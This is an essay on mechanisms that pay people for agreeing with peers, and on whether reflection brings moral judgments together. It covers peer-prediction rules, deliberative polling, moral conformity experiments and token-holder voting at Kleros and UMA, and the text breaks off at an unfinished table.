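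The Correlated Agreement mechanism counts two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict, so graders gain nothing by reporting both as the same answer. Under this rule, no strategy pays more than honesty, and anyone whose answers don't depend on the question earns zero. The mechanism needs only two people and three questions if the payer knows which answers tend to occur together. Otherwise the payer can estimate this from the answers, but needs many more questions.

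### Grading essays by their grammar

A student who doesn't want to read an essay carefully need not toss a coin. She can see at a glance how long it is and whether it is full of grammatical mistakes, and so can every other student. Such features are *low-cost signals*, things that are easy to notice and that people can coordinate on without doing the work the payer wants. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that they undermine the guarantees of the multi-question rules. (Gao had also led the Halloween experiment.)

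Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an invented class that shows the size of the problem. Half the essays are good, and 80% of the good ones are well written, as are 20% of the bad ones. A student who reads for quality judges it correctly 70% of the time, and one who checks the grammar judges the writing correctly 90% of the time. Everyone can see whether an essay is long, which half of them are, and length has nothing to do with quality. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, these figures give the following payments per essay when every student grades in the same way:

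- by quality, 0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08
- by grammar, 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32
- by length, 1 − 0.5 = 0.50

Honest grading by quality is not an equilibrium here. If all the other students grade by quality, a student matches them 59.6% of the time by handing in grammar grades and 58% of the time by handing in quality grades. Grammar grades match more often because essays with good grammar are usually good, and students judge grammar more reliably than quality. Even a student who has already read the essay carefully would earn more by reporting her view of its grammar.

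Gao and colleagues prove two theorems about rules they call *universal*, which work for any group of three or more and don't require the payer to know how people's impressions of quality are distributed. Most agreement payments are universal. The original peer-prediction method is not, because the payer has to know the common prior. The Bayesian truth serum is not either, because its proof requires a very large crowd.

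By the first theorem, every universal rule has some situation in which honest reporting of quality is not *Pareto dominant*, meaning that some other equilibrium pays at least one student more. Suppose students' impressions might vary in either of two patterns, and the rule can elicit honest reports under both. Suppose also that every student earns at least as much under the first pattern as under the second, and some student earns more. In some class, impressions of grammar follow the first pattern and impressions of quality follow the second. The payer sees only grades and doesn't know which pattern to expect, so he pays for grammar grades exactly as he would if they were about quality. Every student then earns at least as much by grading grammar as by grading quality, and some earn more. If there are no two such patterns, no pattern pays better than another, and honest reporting of quality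 cannot be Pareto dominant either.

The second theorem takes effort into account. If impressions of grammar and quality follow the same pattern, grading by either earns the same payments, but students who grade by grammar avoid the reading. Honest reporting of quality is then *Pareto dominated*, since every student is better off if they all grade by grammar.

These short proofs show only that every universal rule fails in some class. In another class, the quality grades might agree so well that reading the essays pays best. Gao and colleagues therefore also examined the main universal rules one by one, using a low-effort signal that everyone sees identically and that splits the essays evenly. Each rule pays at least as much for reporting this signal as for honest grading, even if reading takes no effort. Such a signal is nearly always available, since students could, for example, grade by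 the first letter of the title. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating on an unintended signal may pay better than honesty under their own rule.

### A batch of moral questions

On moral questions, the conventional answer can play the same role as grammar. In an invented example, a payer asks a panel about forty practices, and everyone knows that the conventional answer is "wrong" for twenty and "permissible" for the other twenty. Reflection supports one verdict on each practice, also "wrong" for twenty, and this verdict agrees with the conventional answer on 28 of the forty, or 70%. A member who reflects reaches the verdict that reflection supports 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of other people's.

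Two people who give the conventional answer always agree. Chance agreement is 50%, because the answers are evenly split, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per question. If both reflect, they agree when both are right or both are mistaken, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and each earns 0.18. If one reflects and the other gives the conventional answer, they agree 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, and each earns 0.12.

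| | Peers give the conventional answer | Peers reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Member gives the conventional answer | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Member reflects and reports honestly | 0.12 less effort | 0.18 less effort |

Reflection is an equilibrium only if it costs a member less than 0.06 a question, the difference between 0.18 and 0.12. Giving the conventional answer is an equilibrium whatever reflection costs. A member who reflects alone loses 0.38 in addition to the cost of her effort. Even if reflection took no effort, she would do better by reflecting only if she expected at least 86% of her peers to reflect.

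The payer could raise the payments to cover the effort of reflecting. If members would want £3 to reflect on a question, he must pay at least £50 for each unit in the table. At £50, they would earn £9 a question for reflecting, or £6 after subtracting the £3 for effort, but £25 for giving the conventional answer. If they give conventional answers, the payer also gets the wrong verdict on twelve of the forty practices. He most needed a panel for these twelve, because they are the ones on which the minority view is vindicated.

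The rule does better if the conventional answers are less evenly split. If convention permits 90% of the practices on the list, people who repeat it agree by chance 82% of the time and earn only 0.18. If convention permits all of them, the conventional answer never varies, so repeating it earns nothing.

Gao and colleagues wrote about essays, but their proofs hold for any two signals that a rule can elicit. By analogy, a considered moral judgment is the signal that takes effort and the conventional answer is the one that doesn't, though this analogy has several weak points.

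Reflection can be an equilibrium only if people who reflect tend to reach the same verdicts, and whether they do is an empirical question. In this example, a person who reflects must reach the common verdict more often than convention does. If she were right 65% of the time and convention 70%, she would earn more by giving the conventional answer, even if everyone else reflected and reflection took no effort. A payer would still want her own view, because a hundred people who are each right 65% of the time, with independent mistakes, will almost always have a correct majority. Convention would be wrong on twelve practices however many people repeated it. The payment would then discourage the independent judgments that are most useful when combined.

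The conventional answer must also be easy to know. A new question, such as one raised by an unfamiliar medical technique, may not have a conventional answer. If people could guess the conventional answer only well enough to agree 68% of the time, they would earn no more by guessing than by reflecting. They might still find something else to agree on, such as the position of a church or a political party.

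People may have reasons to be honest other than payment, although Shnayder and colleagues, like most designers of these rules, assume that payment is all they care about. Many people have already thought about some moral questions and can answer them without effort, and some enjoy thinking about them. Others would give up money to say what they believe, though a campaigner might equally say whatever she thinks would lead the payer to the right conclusion.

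How far people would coordinate on the conventional answer is also uncertain, because experiments with earlier schemes that pay people for agreeing have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues list three in which people reported honestly, but few did in the Halloween experiment. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the three offered many possible answers, which made coordination harder. Coordination is easy on moral questions answered "wrong" or "permissible", especially when everyone has known the conventional answer since childhood.

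The assumption that questions look alike before anyone starts work is the least realistic one for moral questions. Two anonymous essays may look much the same before anyone reads them, but a question about whipping sailors is plainly different from one about telling white lies, and people have a good idea of how others will answer each before reflecting. A payer could make moral questions look alike in advance only by hiding what they are about.

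### Paying for what convention leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck try to repair the rules by paying for information that takes expertise or effort to get. They start from the question of which American state is closest to Africa. Most people say Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who is paid for agreement earns more by saying Florida. However, she knows that most people will say Florida, while they don't know that she would say Maine. Kong and Schoenebeck generalise this by assuming that people who have more expertise, or who make more effort, know what those with less would answer.

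In their mechanism, each person gives her own answer and may add what a less careful person would say. The payer ranks the kinds of information, such as length, then grammar, then quality. At each level he pays only for what her answers reveal about a peer's answers beyond what the lower levels already show. In the essay example, he would look for agreement about quality among essays with equally good grammar. A student who checked only the grammar would give all those essays the same grade and earn nothing for quality.

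Kong and Schoenebeck use *mutual information*, which measures how much one person's answers reduce uncertainty about another's. In the invented class, a student who checks length and grammar provides 0.919 units of information about a careful reader's three grades, and a careful reader provides 0.9305, about 1% more. Once the payer knows a peer's length and grammar grades, the careful reader provides 0.0115 units about the peer's quality grade, and the student who checks length and grammar provides only 0.0041. To make reading worthwhile, the payer must weight quality at about 424 and grammar at 0.56. With such a large weight on quality, an error of 0.001 in measuring the information would change a payment of 5 by 0.42.

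The idea works well on the batch of moral questions if the payer knows the conventional answers. He puts the twenty practices that convention permits in one pile and the twenty that it condemns in another, and estimates chance agreement separately for each pile. In the first pile, reflection condemns six practices, and a member who reflects says "wrong" 38% of the time. Two such members agree 68% of the time, against 52.9% by chance, so each earns 0.15. A member who gives the conventional answer says "permissible" to the whole pile and earns nothing, whatever her peers do. Members who expect the others to reflect would therefore reflect at any cost up to 0.15 a question, instead of 0.06. If nobody reflects, everyone earns zero, so the conventional equilibrium still exists but no longer pays best.

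The payer could find out the conventional answers by adapting Kong and Schoenebeck's suggestion for grading, which is to give some graders 15 seconds and the others as long as they need. One London panel would answer immediately, and another would spend a week with the ships' records. The payer would reward the second panel for agreement among its members that the first panel's answers did not predict.

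It is less clear that reflective dissenters relate to conventional people as experts relate to novices. Most dissenters fit the assumption well because they grew up with the conventional view, but a visitor to London could reflect on the slave trade without knowing the city's conventions. A woman brought up among Quakers, many of whom opposed slavery, might misjudge how many other Londoners had private doubts about it. She could still satisfy the assumption if she knew what they would say in public, since the payer needs her to predict only that.

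A more serious difficulty is that people who know what the majority thinks have not necessarily thought more carefully, as with the believers in homeopathy. In an open controversy, both sides know each other's answers. One version of the mechanism learns the hierarchy from the answers. It places one group above another if a member of the first can supply the second group's answers as those of less informed people. An abolitionist could do this with the merchants' answers, and a merchant who thought abolitionists sentimental could do it with theirs, so the payer would have evidence for ranking each group above the other. With essays, teachers can settle the order by saying that quality matters more than grammar, but a payer who ranks the abolitionists above the merchants has already taken a side on the moral question.

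Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge other limits. One version of their mechanism requires everyone to know the hierarchy beforehand, and their proof for the version that learns it requires an unlimited number of questions. They had not tested the mechanism on real people. Their assumption can also fail if careless graders coordinate on something a careful reader would never think of, such as the third letter of the third word. Members of a moral panel could similarly coordinate on a newspaper's editorials, which someone who had spent the week reading ships' records might not have seen.

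### Comparing dissenters with one another

The rules described so far compare each person with others drawn from the whole panel, which puts members of a minority school of thought at a disadvantage. Suppose a fifth of the panel belongs to a school whose verdicts, on reflection, match the majority's on only 40% of the practices. Everyone reflects, and each person reaches her own school's verdict 80% of the time. A minority member then agrees with someone from her own school 68% of the time and with someone from the majority 46.4% of the time, a little less than chance. If the payer chooses her peers at random, she earns an average of about 0.007 a question, while a majority member earns 0.137, even though both reflected equally carefully and reported equally honestly.

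If the payer compared her only with members of her own school, she would earn 0.18, the same as everyone else. Several researchers have looked for ways to sort people into types. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a method by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues that combines Correlated Agreement with grouping, so that a payer with a mixed population needs fewer answers to estimate which answers go together. If payers grouped people this way on moral questions, those with a minority view would no longer lose money merely because their view is rare. None of the earlier rules does this for dissenters when everyone already knows how many there are.

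Grouping does not remove signals that take little effort to get, however, and may supply better ones. A school of thought often has a doctrine, and its members can learn the doctrine more easily than they can think through forty practices. If they all repeat it, and it condemns half of the practices, each earns 0.5 a question. A member who doubts part of the doctrine then loses money by saying so, as a dissenter would on the whole panel, and the payer would be rewarding loyalty to a smaller group.

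The first few people to hold a view may also have nobody to be compared with. If one member of the panel condemns a practice for reasons that no one else has thought of, the payer cannot form a group around her, and she earns less by answering honestly than by giving the answers of an existing group. Grouping also leaves the payer with several sets of answers and no way to choose between them. Kong and Schoenebeck similarly say that Agarwal's method cannot be used to identify expertise.

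### Checking a few answers

Gao and colleagues recommend giving up agreement payments where a payer can obtain a few reliable answers. When students grade essays for a class, for example, teaching assistants can grade some of the same essays. The students don't know which essays will be checked, so they have to grade each one as if it might be. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using these *spot checks*. In both, the payer compares a checked grade with the assistant's. For unchecked grades, he uses an agreement payment in the combined scheme and pays a fixed sum under plain checking.

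The combined scheme might seem to need fewer checks, since it also uses what students reveal about one another. Their third theorem shows that it doesn't, on one condition. Without any checks, and if reading cost nothing, grading by the low-cost signal must be an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as much as honest grading. Under this condition, plain checking can make honest work the best choice, whatever other students do, with no more checks than the combined scheme needs merely to make it the best-paid equilibrium. Gao and colleagues show that every universal rule they knew of meets the condition if the low-cost signal splits the essays evenly. (For the rules that also ask for predictions, they add a mild requirement on the scoring rule.)

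Under plain checking, a student only weighs her effort against the chance of a check. Under the combined scheme, she also gives up the money she could earn by agreeing with everyone else, so the checks must outweigh that as well.

Suppose that, for the moral batch, the payer has a source that always gives the verdict that reflection supports, and that reflecting costs a member 0.03 a question. On a checked question, the payer compares her answer with the source's and subtracts chance agreement, so she earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for reflecting and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for giving the conventional answer. With plain checking, the payer needs to check 30% of the answers for the extra 0.1 to cover her effort. If he uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for the unchecked answers, he has to check about 83% before a panel that reflects earns more, after effort, than one that repeats convention. If he makes every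 payment ten times larger, he needs to check only 3% with plain checking but still about 77% with the combined scheme.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had reached a more hopeful conclusion about combining the two. They proved that even a tiny chance of being compared with a trusted rater rules out the equilibria in which nobody works, and the payer need not know which raters are trustworthy. But the lazy raters in their model answer at random and earn nothing, so a small reward is enough to get them to work. Lazy members of the moral panel earn 0.5 a question by agreeing with one another, and they would risk most of that by starting to reflect.

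There is some evidence that plain checking works. Wright, Leyton-Brown and a colleague built a peer-grading system of this kind, and Gao and colleagues report that it worked well over three years in a large class. Their comparison assumes that the payer cares only about the number of checks, not the total paid, which suits grades and points better than money. It also assumes that careful work predicts the trusted answer better than the low-effort signal does. If the trusted source only repeated convention, checking against it would pay people 0.5 for the conventional answer and 0.12 for reflecting.

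On a moral question, the payer has to justify his choice of whose verdicts to score answers against. Students usually accept that a teaching assistant may grade their work by the standards of the course, but a London payer in 1780 might well have trusted a bishop or a judge who saw nothing wrong with the slave trade. He could instead follow Rawls, choosing people for how they judge and not for what they conclude, and pay them the same fee whatever they decided. He would then have some reason to treat their verdicts as considered judgments, though supporters and critics of the slave trade would probably still argue about who should serve and what they should read. Panel members, however, would be paid for predicting what the people he chose thought, and those who knew these people well could do that without reflecting on the question.

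## What reflection does to moral agreement

Members of the invented panel that judged forty practices were assumed to agree with one another 68% of the time after reflecting. Whether real people come close to that figure depends on what reflection does to their opinions. It might bring people's opinions closer together, or it might make them act more firmly on views that already divide them.

### Asking people what is right before they choose

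Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, expected people's choices to move apart. In his model a person weighs three things: the action that earns her most (C), the action that is normal in her group (N) and the action she thinks right (M). The further her action a lies from each of them, the worse off she is:

U(a) = −α(a − C)² − β(a − N)² − γ(a − M)²

The weights α, β and γ show how much she cares about money, conformity and her own ideal. Her best action is the average of C, N and M, weighted in this way. If two people differ only in their ideals, x and y, their actions differ by

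γ / (α + β + γ) × |x − y|

With equal weights, the gap between the two people's actions is a third of the gap between their ideals. If thinking about right and wrong doubles γ, both people act less selfishly, but the gap between their actions grows to half the gap between their ideals. Seeing what others do should raise β and bring their actions closer together again, unless it mainly reminds them how far other people fall short of their ideals, in which case it raises γ instead.

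Kurschilgen tested this at the University of Bonn with 640 people, mostly undergraduates. Half of them were dictators, who each made 36 choices between two ways of dividing money with a recipient. Option B paid the dictator ten tokens (ten euro cents) less than option A and either raised or lowered the recipient's income. The dictator was richer than the recipient under both options in half of the choices, and poorer under both in the other half.

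People with different ideals agree about some of these choices. A richer dictator will give up some of her own income to raise the recipient's, whether she wants the largest total income, equality, or, following Rawls, to help the worst off. When the dictator is poorer, the three ideals conflict. Someone who wants the largest total will choose 100 tokens for herself and 204 for the recipient over 110 and 120. Someone who wants equality will choose 80 and 96 over 90 and 180, which leaves both with less.

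Kurschilgen asked some participants, before they knew whether they would be dictators or recipients, which option was morally right in each of the 36 cases. He paid nothing for these answers and kept them private. He also showed some participants what share of earlier dictators had chosen each option, either with the moral questions or without them. The table gives results for 266 dictators and leaves out 54 whose choices were inconsistent. The spread is the standard deviation of choices when the dictator was poorer.

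| | Tokens given up, no news of peers | Tokens given up, with news of peers | Spread, no news of peers | Spread, with news of peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked what is right | 37 | 32 | 33 | 28 |
| Asked what is right | 71 | 60 | 44 | 37 |

The moral questions nearly doubled what dictators gave up and increased the spread by about a third. Men's choices moved about 46 tokens closer to the ideal of the largest total, while women's moved about 25 tokens closer to equality. Telling people that earlier dictators had mostly taken the money did not significantly change what they did or what they called right. Kurschilgen warns that the many percentages they were shown may have overwhelmed them. Only 83 of the dictators he analysed had answered the moral questions, so he could have missed a modest effect of peers.

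People disagreed more in their opinions than in their choices. Of those 83 dictators, 47% thought it right to raise the recipient's income whether the dictator was richer or poorer, 18% followed Rawls's principle, 18% favoured equality and 14% thought it right to keep the money. On these figures, two of them chosen at random would agree about 70% of the time on whether a richer dictator should pay to help, but only about 36% of the time on whether a poorer dictator should raise the recipient's income, lower it or leave it alone.

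Kurschilgen did not ask the other dictators for their opinions, so his experiment cannot show whether reflecting changed anyone's ideal. In his model, he assumes that it doesn't, and that people act on ideals they already had. Participants also had only a few minutes and read no arguments. But the experiment does rule out one common explanation for their moral disagreement, a lack of facts, because every sum of money was on the screen.

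### A weekend of argument

Deliberative polls, which James Fishkin of Stanford University has run since the 1990s, come closer to the conditions Rawls set for considered judgments. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire and reads balanced briefing papers. Participants then discuss the papers in small moderated groups, which are not asked to reach a consensus, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterward, they answer the same questionnaire again in confidence.

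In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports how their opinions changed. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), as did a control group of 844 who did not attend. On 26 of the proposals, the parties were far apart at the start, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The table shows average ratings for four of these.

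| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Continue DACA | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9, 3.21 | 7.0, 6.47 | 3.07, 3.26 |

DACA protects people whose parents brought them to the United States illegally as children. Republican support for it rose from 36% to 61% over the weekend, so a minority view within the party became the majority view. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The share of Democrats who did not oppose admitting fewer refugees fell from 42% to 25%. The two parties stayed about as far apart on the Green New Deal and on oil and gas. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

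Republicans who came to support DACA were moving towards the view that most people in the room probably already held, since 89% of Democrats supported the programme. They may have been persuaded, or they may have gone along with the room, although the confidential questionnaire gave them little reason to. The refugee question is a better test because the room was evenly split on it, so participants had no majority to follow. Siu reports in *Deliberative Polling on Immigration* that the whole sample's score for admitting fewer refugees still fell from 0.499 to 0.345. These scores appear to be average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

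Whether the smaller side gained depended on the topic. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each participant's ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and surveyed the participants again ten months later.

| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
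| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

On average, participants leaned liberal on every subject at the start. They became more conservative on the economy, where some of the most ambitious plans for redistribution lost up to 40 percentage points of support among Democrats. They became more liberal on immigration and foreign policy, and slightly more liberal on health care and the environment. These averages don't show how many people held each view, but they give no sign that deliberation helps minority views as such.

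Most of the changes had faded ten months later, after an unusually bitter election campaign. The lasting effect on these scores appears to be nil compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that people running a public consultation need to know what participants think while the arguments are fresh, and that memories naturally fade. That is reasonable for a government seeking advice, but anyone who wants to know what reflection would lead people to believe has two candidates, the views people held at the end of the weekend and the views they held once they were back among their friends and news channels. The first have the better claim to be considered judgments, although few people kept them.

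The weekend also combined several things that a payer might want to separate. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. A London payer who sent each panel member home with the ships' records might therefore get back much the same verdicts, and would have to bring the members together to argue. Because the questions were about policy, some participants may also have changed their minds about a policy's effects but not their values.

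### Going along with the group for nothing

A drawback of bringing people together is that they adjust their moral verdicts to the group even when nobody pays them to. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had given an obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer in about a third of these trials. Kundu and Cummins (2013) found a similar effect when people answered moral dilemmas aloud after a group of actors. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) also found it in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, mostly when the presence of others was strong.

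*Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura and two co-authors, 2024) reports a more recent test, held on Zoom. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 120 unpaid adults through local websites and newspapers. Each participant answered twelve dilemmas aloud, either alone with the experimenter or after four actors who posed as other participants. On eight dilemmas, all the actors gave the answer that most people in earlier studies had rejected. The other four dilemmas were meant to make the actors look less suspicious, and no participant guessed the purpose of the experiment.

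One dilemma asked whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Nobody who answered alone said yes, but 15% did after hearing four actors do so. Another dilemma asked whether a clinic may cut short a woman's life-saving dialysis so that two other patients avoid two days of nausea. The share who accepted this rose from 5% alone to 23% in the group. The group could also make people stricter. Alone, 78% of participants said they would break the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb, compared with 62% after the actors all refused.

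The shift towards the group was statistically significant on four of the eight dilemmas. On the other four, answers moved the same way by 8 to 14 percentage points, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from chance. The average shift across all eight was about 14 points. Most people therefore kept their verdicts about killing, while a minority changed theirs after hearing four strangers give one-word answers.

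Results conflict on which moral verdicts change most easily. Bostyn and Roets (2016), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, found that people conformed strongly to majorities that put moral rules first, and little to majorities that judged by consequences. The Zoom experiment does not support that difference, since the average shift was 12.75 points towards the stricter answers and 14.5 towards the others. Results also differ on whether people conform when they only see other people's views in writing. Paruzel-Czachura and her co-authors cite several studies in which statistics about those views changed moral verdicts, but Lisciandra and colleagues found no effect when participants only read the others' answers on a screen. Kurschilgen's dictators, who sat in closed cubicles and saw percentages, did not conform either, though the percentages showed what people had done rather than what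 they thought right.

These experiments do not show clearly whether people change their minds or only their answers. The Zoom participants did not state a view before the actors spoke, so some may have had no firm opinion and taken the others' agreement as evidence. Others may have kept their opinion and not wanted to say it. *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely* (2019) describes experiments in which people often repeated a group's unusual moral judgment, more often on ambiguous questions, and their private opinions generally followed.

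If a payer's panel agrees more after a week of discussion than before it, he cannot tell from the answers whether the members found the same good reasons or followed whoever spoke first. The Dallas organisers guarded against conformity by never asking for a show of hands and by collecting the final answers in confidence. A payer could do the same, but paying members to match each other's answers restores the pressure to conform that these measures removed.

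### What it would mean for reflection to vindicate a minority

So far, a vindicated minority view has meant one that few people hold but most would hold after reflection. Calling a view vindicated in this sense is a prediction about actual people. Someone may instead mean that an ideally informed and impartial person would hold the view, even if few real people ever do, or simply that the view is true.

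Results such as those from Dallas bear directly on the forecast. They show that a majority of Republicans who spent part of a weekend discussing immigration could come to support DACA, and that opposition to an ambitious redistribution plan could grow among Democrats. But the evidence is limited to the people who came, the briefing papers they read and when they answered. If the forecast is about what people would think for the rest of their lives, the follow-up survey is evidence that most of the changes would not last.

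Nobody can recruit an ideally informed person, so evidence about her verdicts has to be indirect. If people's verdicts kept moving in the same direction as researchers gave them more facts, more time and more balanced arguments, it would be natural to suppose that hers lie further in that direction. This inference could fail in cases like that of Kurschilgen's dictators, who already knew every relevant fact and gave their opinions before they knew which role they would have. Neither ignorance nor self-interest, then, explains much of their disagreement. Someone who thinks that all ideal judges would agree about these choices has to say what such a judge would have that the dictators lacked. If the answer is a proper regard for equality, the definition of an ideal judge already assumes one side of the dispute.

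A survey can show that the view is true only if reflection leads people towards moral truth, and realists and their critics disagree about whether it does. Changes in opinion alone can't settle that disagreement. Within a year, the Dallas participants became much less willing to turn refugees away and then drifted most of the way back, even though the moral truth about refugees did not change in that time.

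An agreement payment can at best reward a view that others on the panel will come to hold, so it could serve only the first meaning.

### Convergence and lasting schools

The case for convergence is that people disagree largely because each side has heard only its own arguments. Fishkin and his colleagues therefore expected the Dallas weekend to reduce polarization, and the parties did move significantly closer on 20 of the 26 divisive proposals. Even the most committed partisans moved. Republicans who had rated the proposal to admit fewer refugees 10 rated it 6.49 on average afterwards. People at the end of a scale can only move one way, but most of the changes on immigration remained significant when compared with the control group. Fishkin and his colleagues also mention the large shifts in American opinion on civil rights and same-sex marriage, though those took years and involved protests,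 court cases and new generations as well as argument.

On the opposing view, argument gives people better defences for what they already believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people accept arguments for their own side without much scrutiny and look for faults in the others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that people who talk mostly with like-minded friends become more extreme, because they hear more arguments for their side and want to keep up with the group. A deliberative poll is designed to remove most of these influences, so its results are weak evidence of how people reflect in ordinary life. Large gaps also remained at the end of the weekend, including one of about 5 points out of 10 between Democrats and Republicans on the Green New Deal. Where people rank equality and total income differently, as in Bonn, the disagreement may not come from arguments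 that one side hasn't heard.

We should expect different match rates in the two cases. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each person who reflects reaches the verdict of her own school of thought with a certain reliability, with mistakes independent across people. If everyone belongs to one school, match rates work as they did for the forty practices. If two schools have opposite verdicts and 70% of people belong to the larger one, many pairs disagree because their members belong to different schools.

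| Reliability | Match rate, one school | Match rate, two schools (70% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 51% |
| 80% | 68% | 53% |
| 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 58% |

With one school, better thinking steadily raises the match rate. With two, even perfect thinking cannot raise it above 58% on this question, while people who all repeat the conventional answer match every time. On questions where the two schools agree, the first column applies to everyone. The result therefore depends on how many of a payer's questions divide the schools, and in Bonn that changed with a detail as small as whether the dictator was richer or poorer.

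As people converge on a view, agreement can also fall before it rises. When 30% of people hold a view and everyone answers honestly, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. If the view spreads to half of them, the match rate falls to 50%, and it does not return to 58% until 70% hold the view. Among Republicans in Dallas, support for DACA rose by 25 points over the weekend, but the match rate between two Republicans fell from 54% to 52%. The match rate between a Republican and a Democrat rose from 39% to 60%, because Republicans were moving towards a view that nearly all Democrats already held. These rates count everyone as either supporting the programme or not.

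If Republicans had been paid for matching one another's answers, the weekend would thus not have raised their payments, even though it changed a quarter of their answers. Two Republicans who both repeated their party's usual line would have matched every time. The payment would have favoured reflection only if the payer had compared Republicans with Democrats, and he would have had to know beforehand which group would move to the other's position.

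## Token-holder votes that fine the minority

Some online services already pay people who vote with the majority on a verdict and fine those who don't. These services run on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly. A program on a blockchain can hold two people's money and release it to whichever of them is right, but it can't determine who that is. Two of the services, Kleros and UMA, therefore put the question to a vote among people who own a particular digital token.

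### Truth as the focal answer

Vitalik Buterin's *SchellingCoin* (2014) proposed a scheme of this kind for Ethereum, the blockchain he co-founded. Its main example was the dollar price of Ethereum's currency. Each user submits an answer in scrambled form, so that nobody can copy it, and reveals it later. The program then rewards everyone whose answer falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, and a "Schelling point" is another term for a focal answer. Buterin imagined two prisoners who go free only if they separately pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people pick 100,000 because it stands out. He argued that the truth stands out in the same way and called it "arguably the most powerful Schelling point". Detectives rely on this when they question suspects in separate rooms, since honest suspects tell matching stories and liars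 find it hard to choose the same lie.

This argument works when there are many possible lies, as when a suspect could invent any number of stories. A panelist who must say "wrong" or "permissible" has only one possible lie, and if that lie is the conventional answer, she already knows what it is. Suppose the London payer used Buterin's rule and sorted "permissible" below "wrong". If 40% of the panel dissented, only 37.5% of the dissenters would be rewarded, and if 20% dissented, none would. A dissenter would expect a 25% chance of a reward if she reported her verdict honestly and a 60% chance if she denied it.

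Buterin had factual questions in mind, such as the temperature in Berlin, and he expected problems even with those. Anyone who controlled more than half the votes could set the answer, and someone with 49% could announce a false value and frighten others into voting for it. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) then described a cheap form of bribery that Andrew Miller had devised. The briber promises voters slightly more than the usual reward for backing a false answer, but only if that answer loses. Each voter earns more by backing it, whatever the others do, so it wins and the briber owes nothing. Buterin called the assumption that voters will be honest because they expect others to be honest "new and untested".

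### Juries at Kleros and votes at UMA

Kleros works like a court. It reports that it has run since 2018, has decided more than a thousand cases, and has over 760 active jurors in 23 specialised courts. Its white paper opens with an example in which Alice is unhappy with a website built for her by Bob, a freelancer, and a software developer in Nairobi helps judge the dispute on his bus ride to work.

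Jurors choose a court and deposit PNK, the service's token. The program draws a jury at random, and people who have deposited more tokens are more likely to be drawn. It then locks some of each juror's tokens until the case ends. In the Humanity Court, according to Kleros, it locks 5,000 PNK per vote on Ethereum, or 1,200 of an equivalent token on the Gnosis blockchain. Jurors whose votes don't match the final decision lose their locked tokens. The others get theirs back, along with a share of the jury's fees and of the lost tokens.

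Either party can appeal to a larger jury. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* explains that the number of jurors, and therefore the cost, grows exponentially with each appeal, so most parties will appeal only a few times or not at all.

In UMA, according to its *FAQs*, someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, usually between two hours and two days, it stands. A challenger also puts down a bond, and the question then goes to everyone who has deposited UMA tokens, rather than to a jury. Votes are weighted by the size of the deposit. Voters have a day to submit hidden votes and another day to reveal them.

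An answer wins only if at least five million tokens are voted and voters holding 65% of all deposited tokens choose it. Otherwise, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the question goes to another round, and voters can delete it after four failed rounds. Anyone who chose a losing answer or did not vote loses 0.1% of their deposit to those who chose the winner. There is no larger body to appeal to. UMA tells voters that the correct vote is whatever the consensus of voters chose.

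UMA votes usually produce large majorities. When a member proposed raising the threshold from 50% to 65%, voters learned that the change would have affected only 6 of 291 questions in 2025. Many of the 291 questions may have had obvious answers, but the fine also encourages voters to join the majority when the answer isn't obvious.

### What it costs to dissent

Suppose a UMA voter with 10,000 tokens on deposit thinks the fair verdict differs from the one she expects to win. Everyone votes, and holders of 90% of the tokens vote for whichever answer wins. A Kleros juror in the same position sits on a jury of three, has locked 5,000 PNK, and is sure the other two will give the expected verdict. In the table, F stands for the fees the three jurors share.

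| | UMA: expected verdict wins | UMA: her verdict wins | Kleros: expected verdict stands | Kleros: appeal reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
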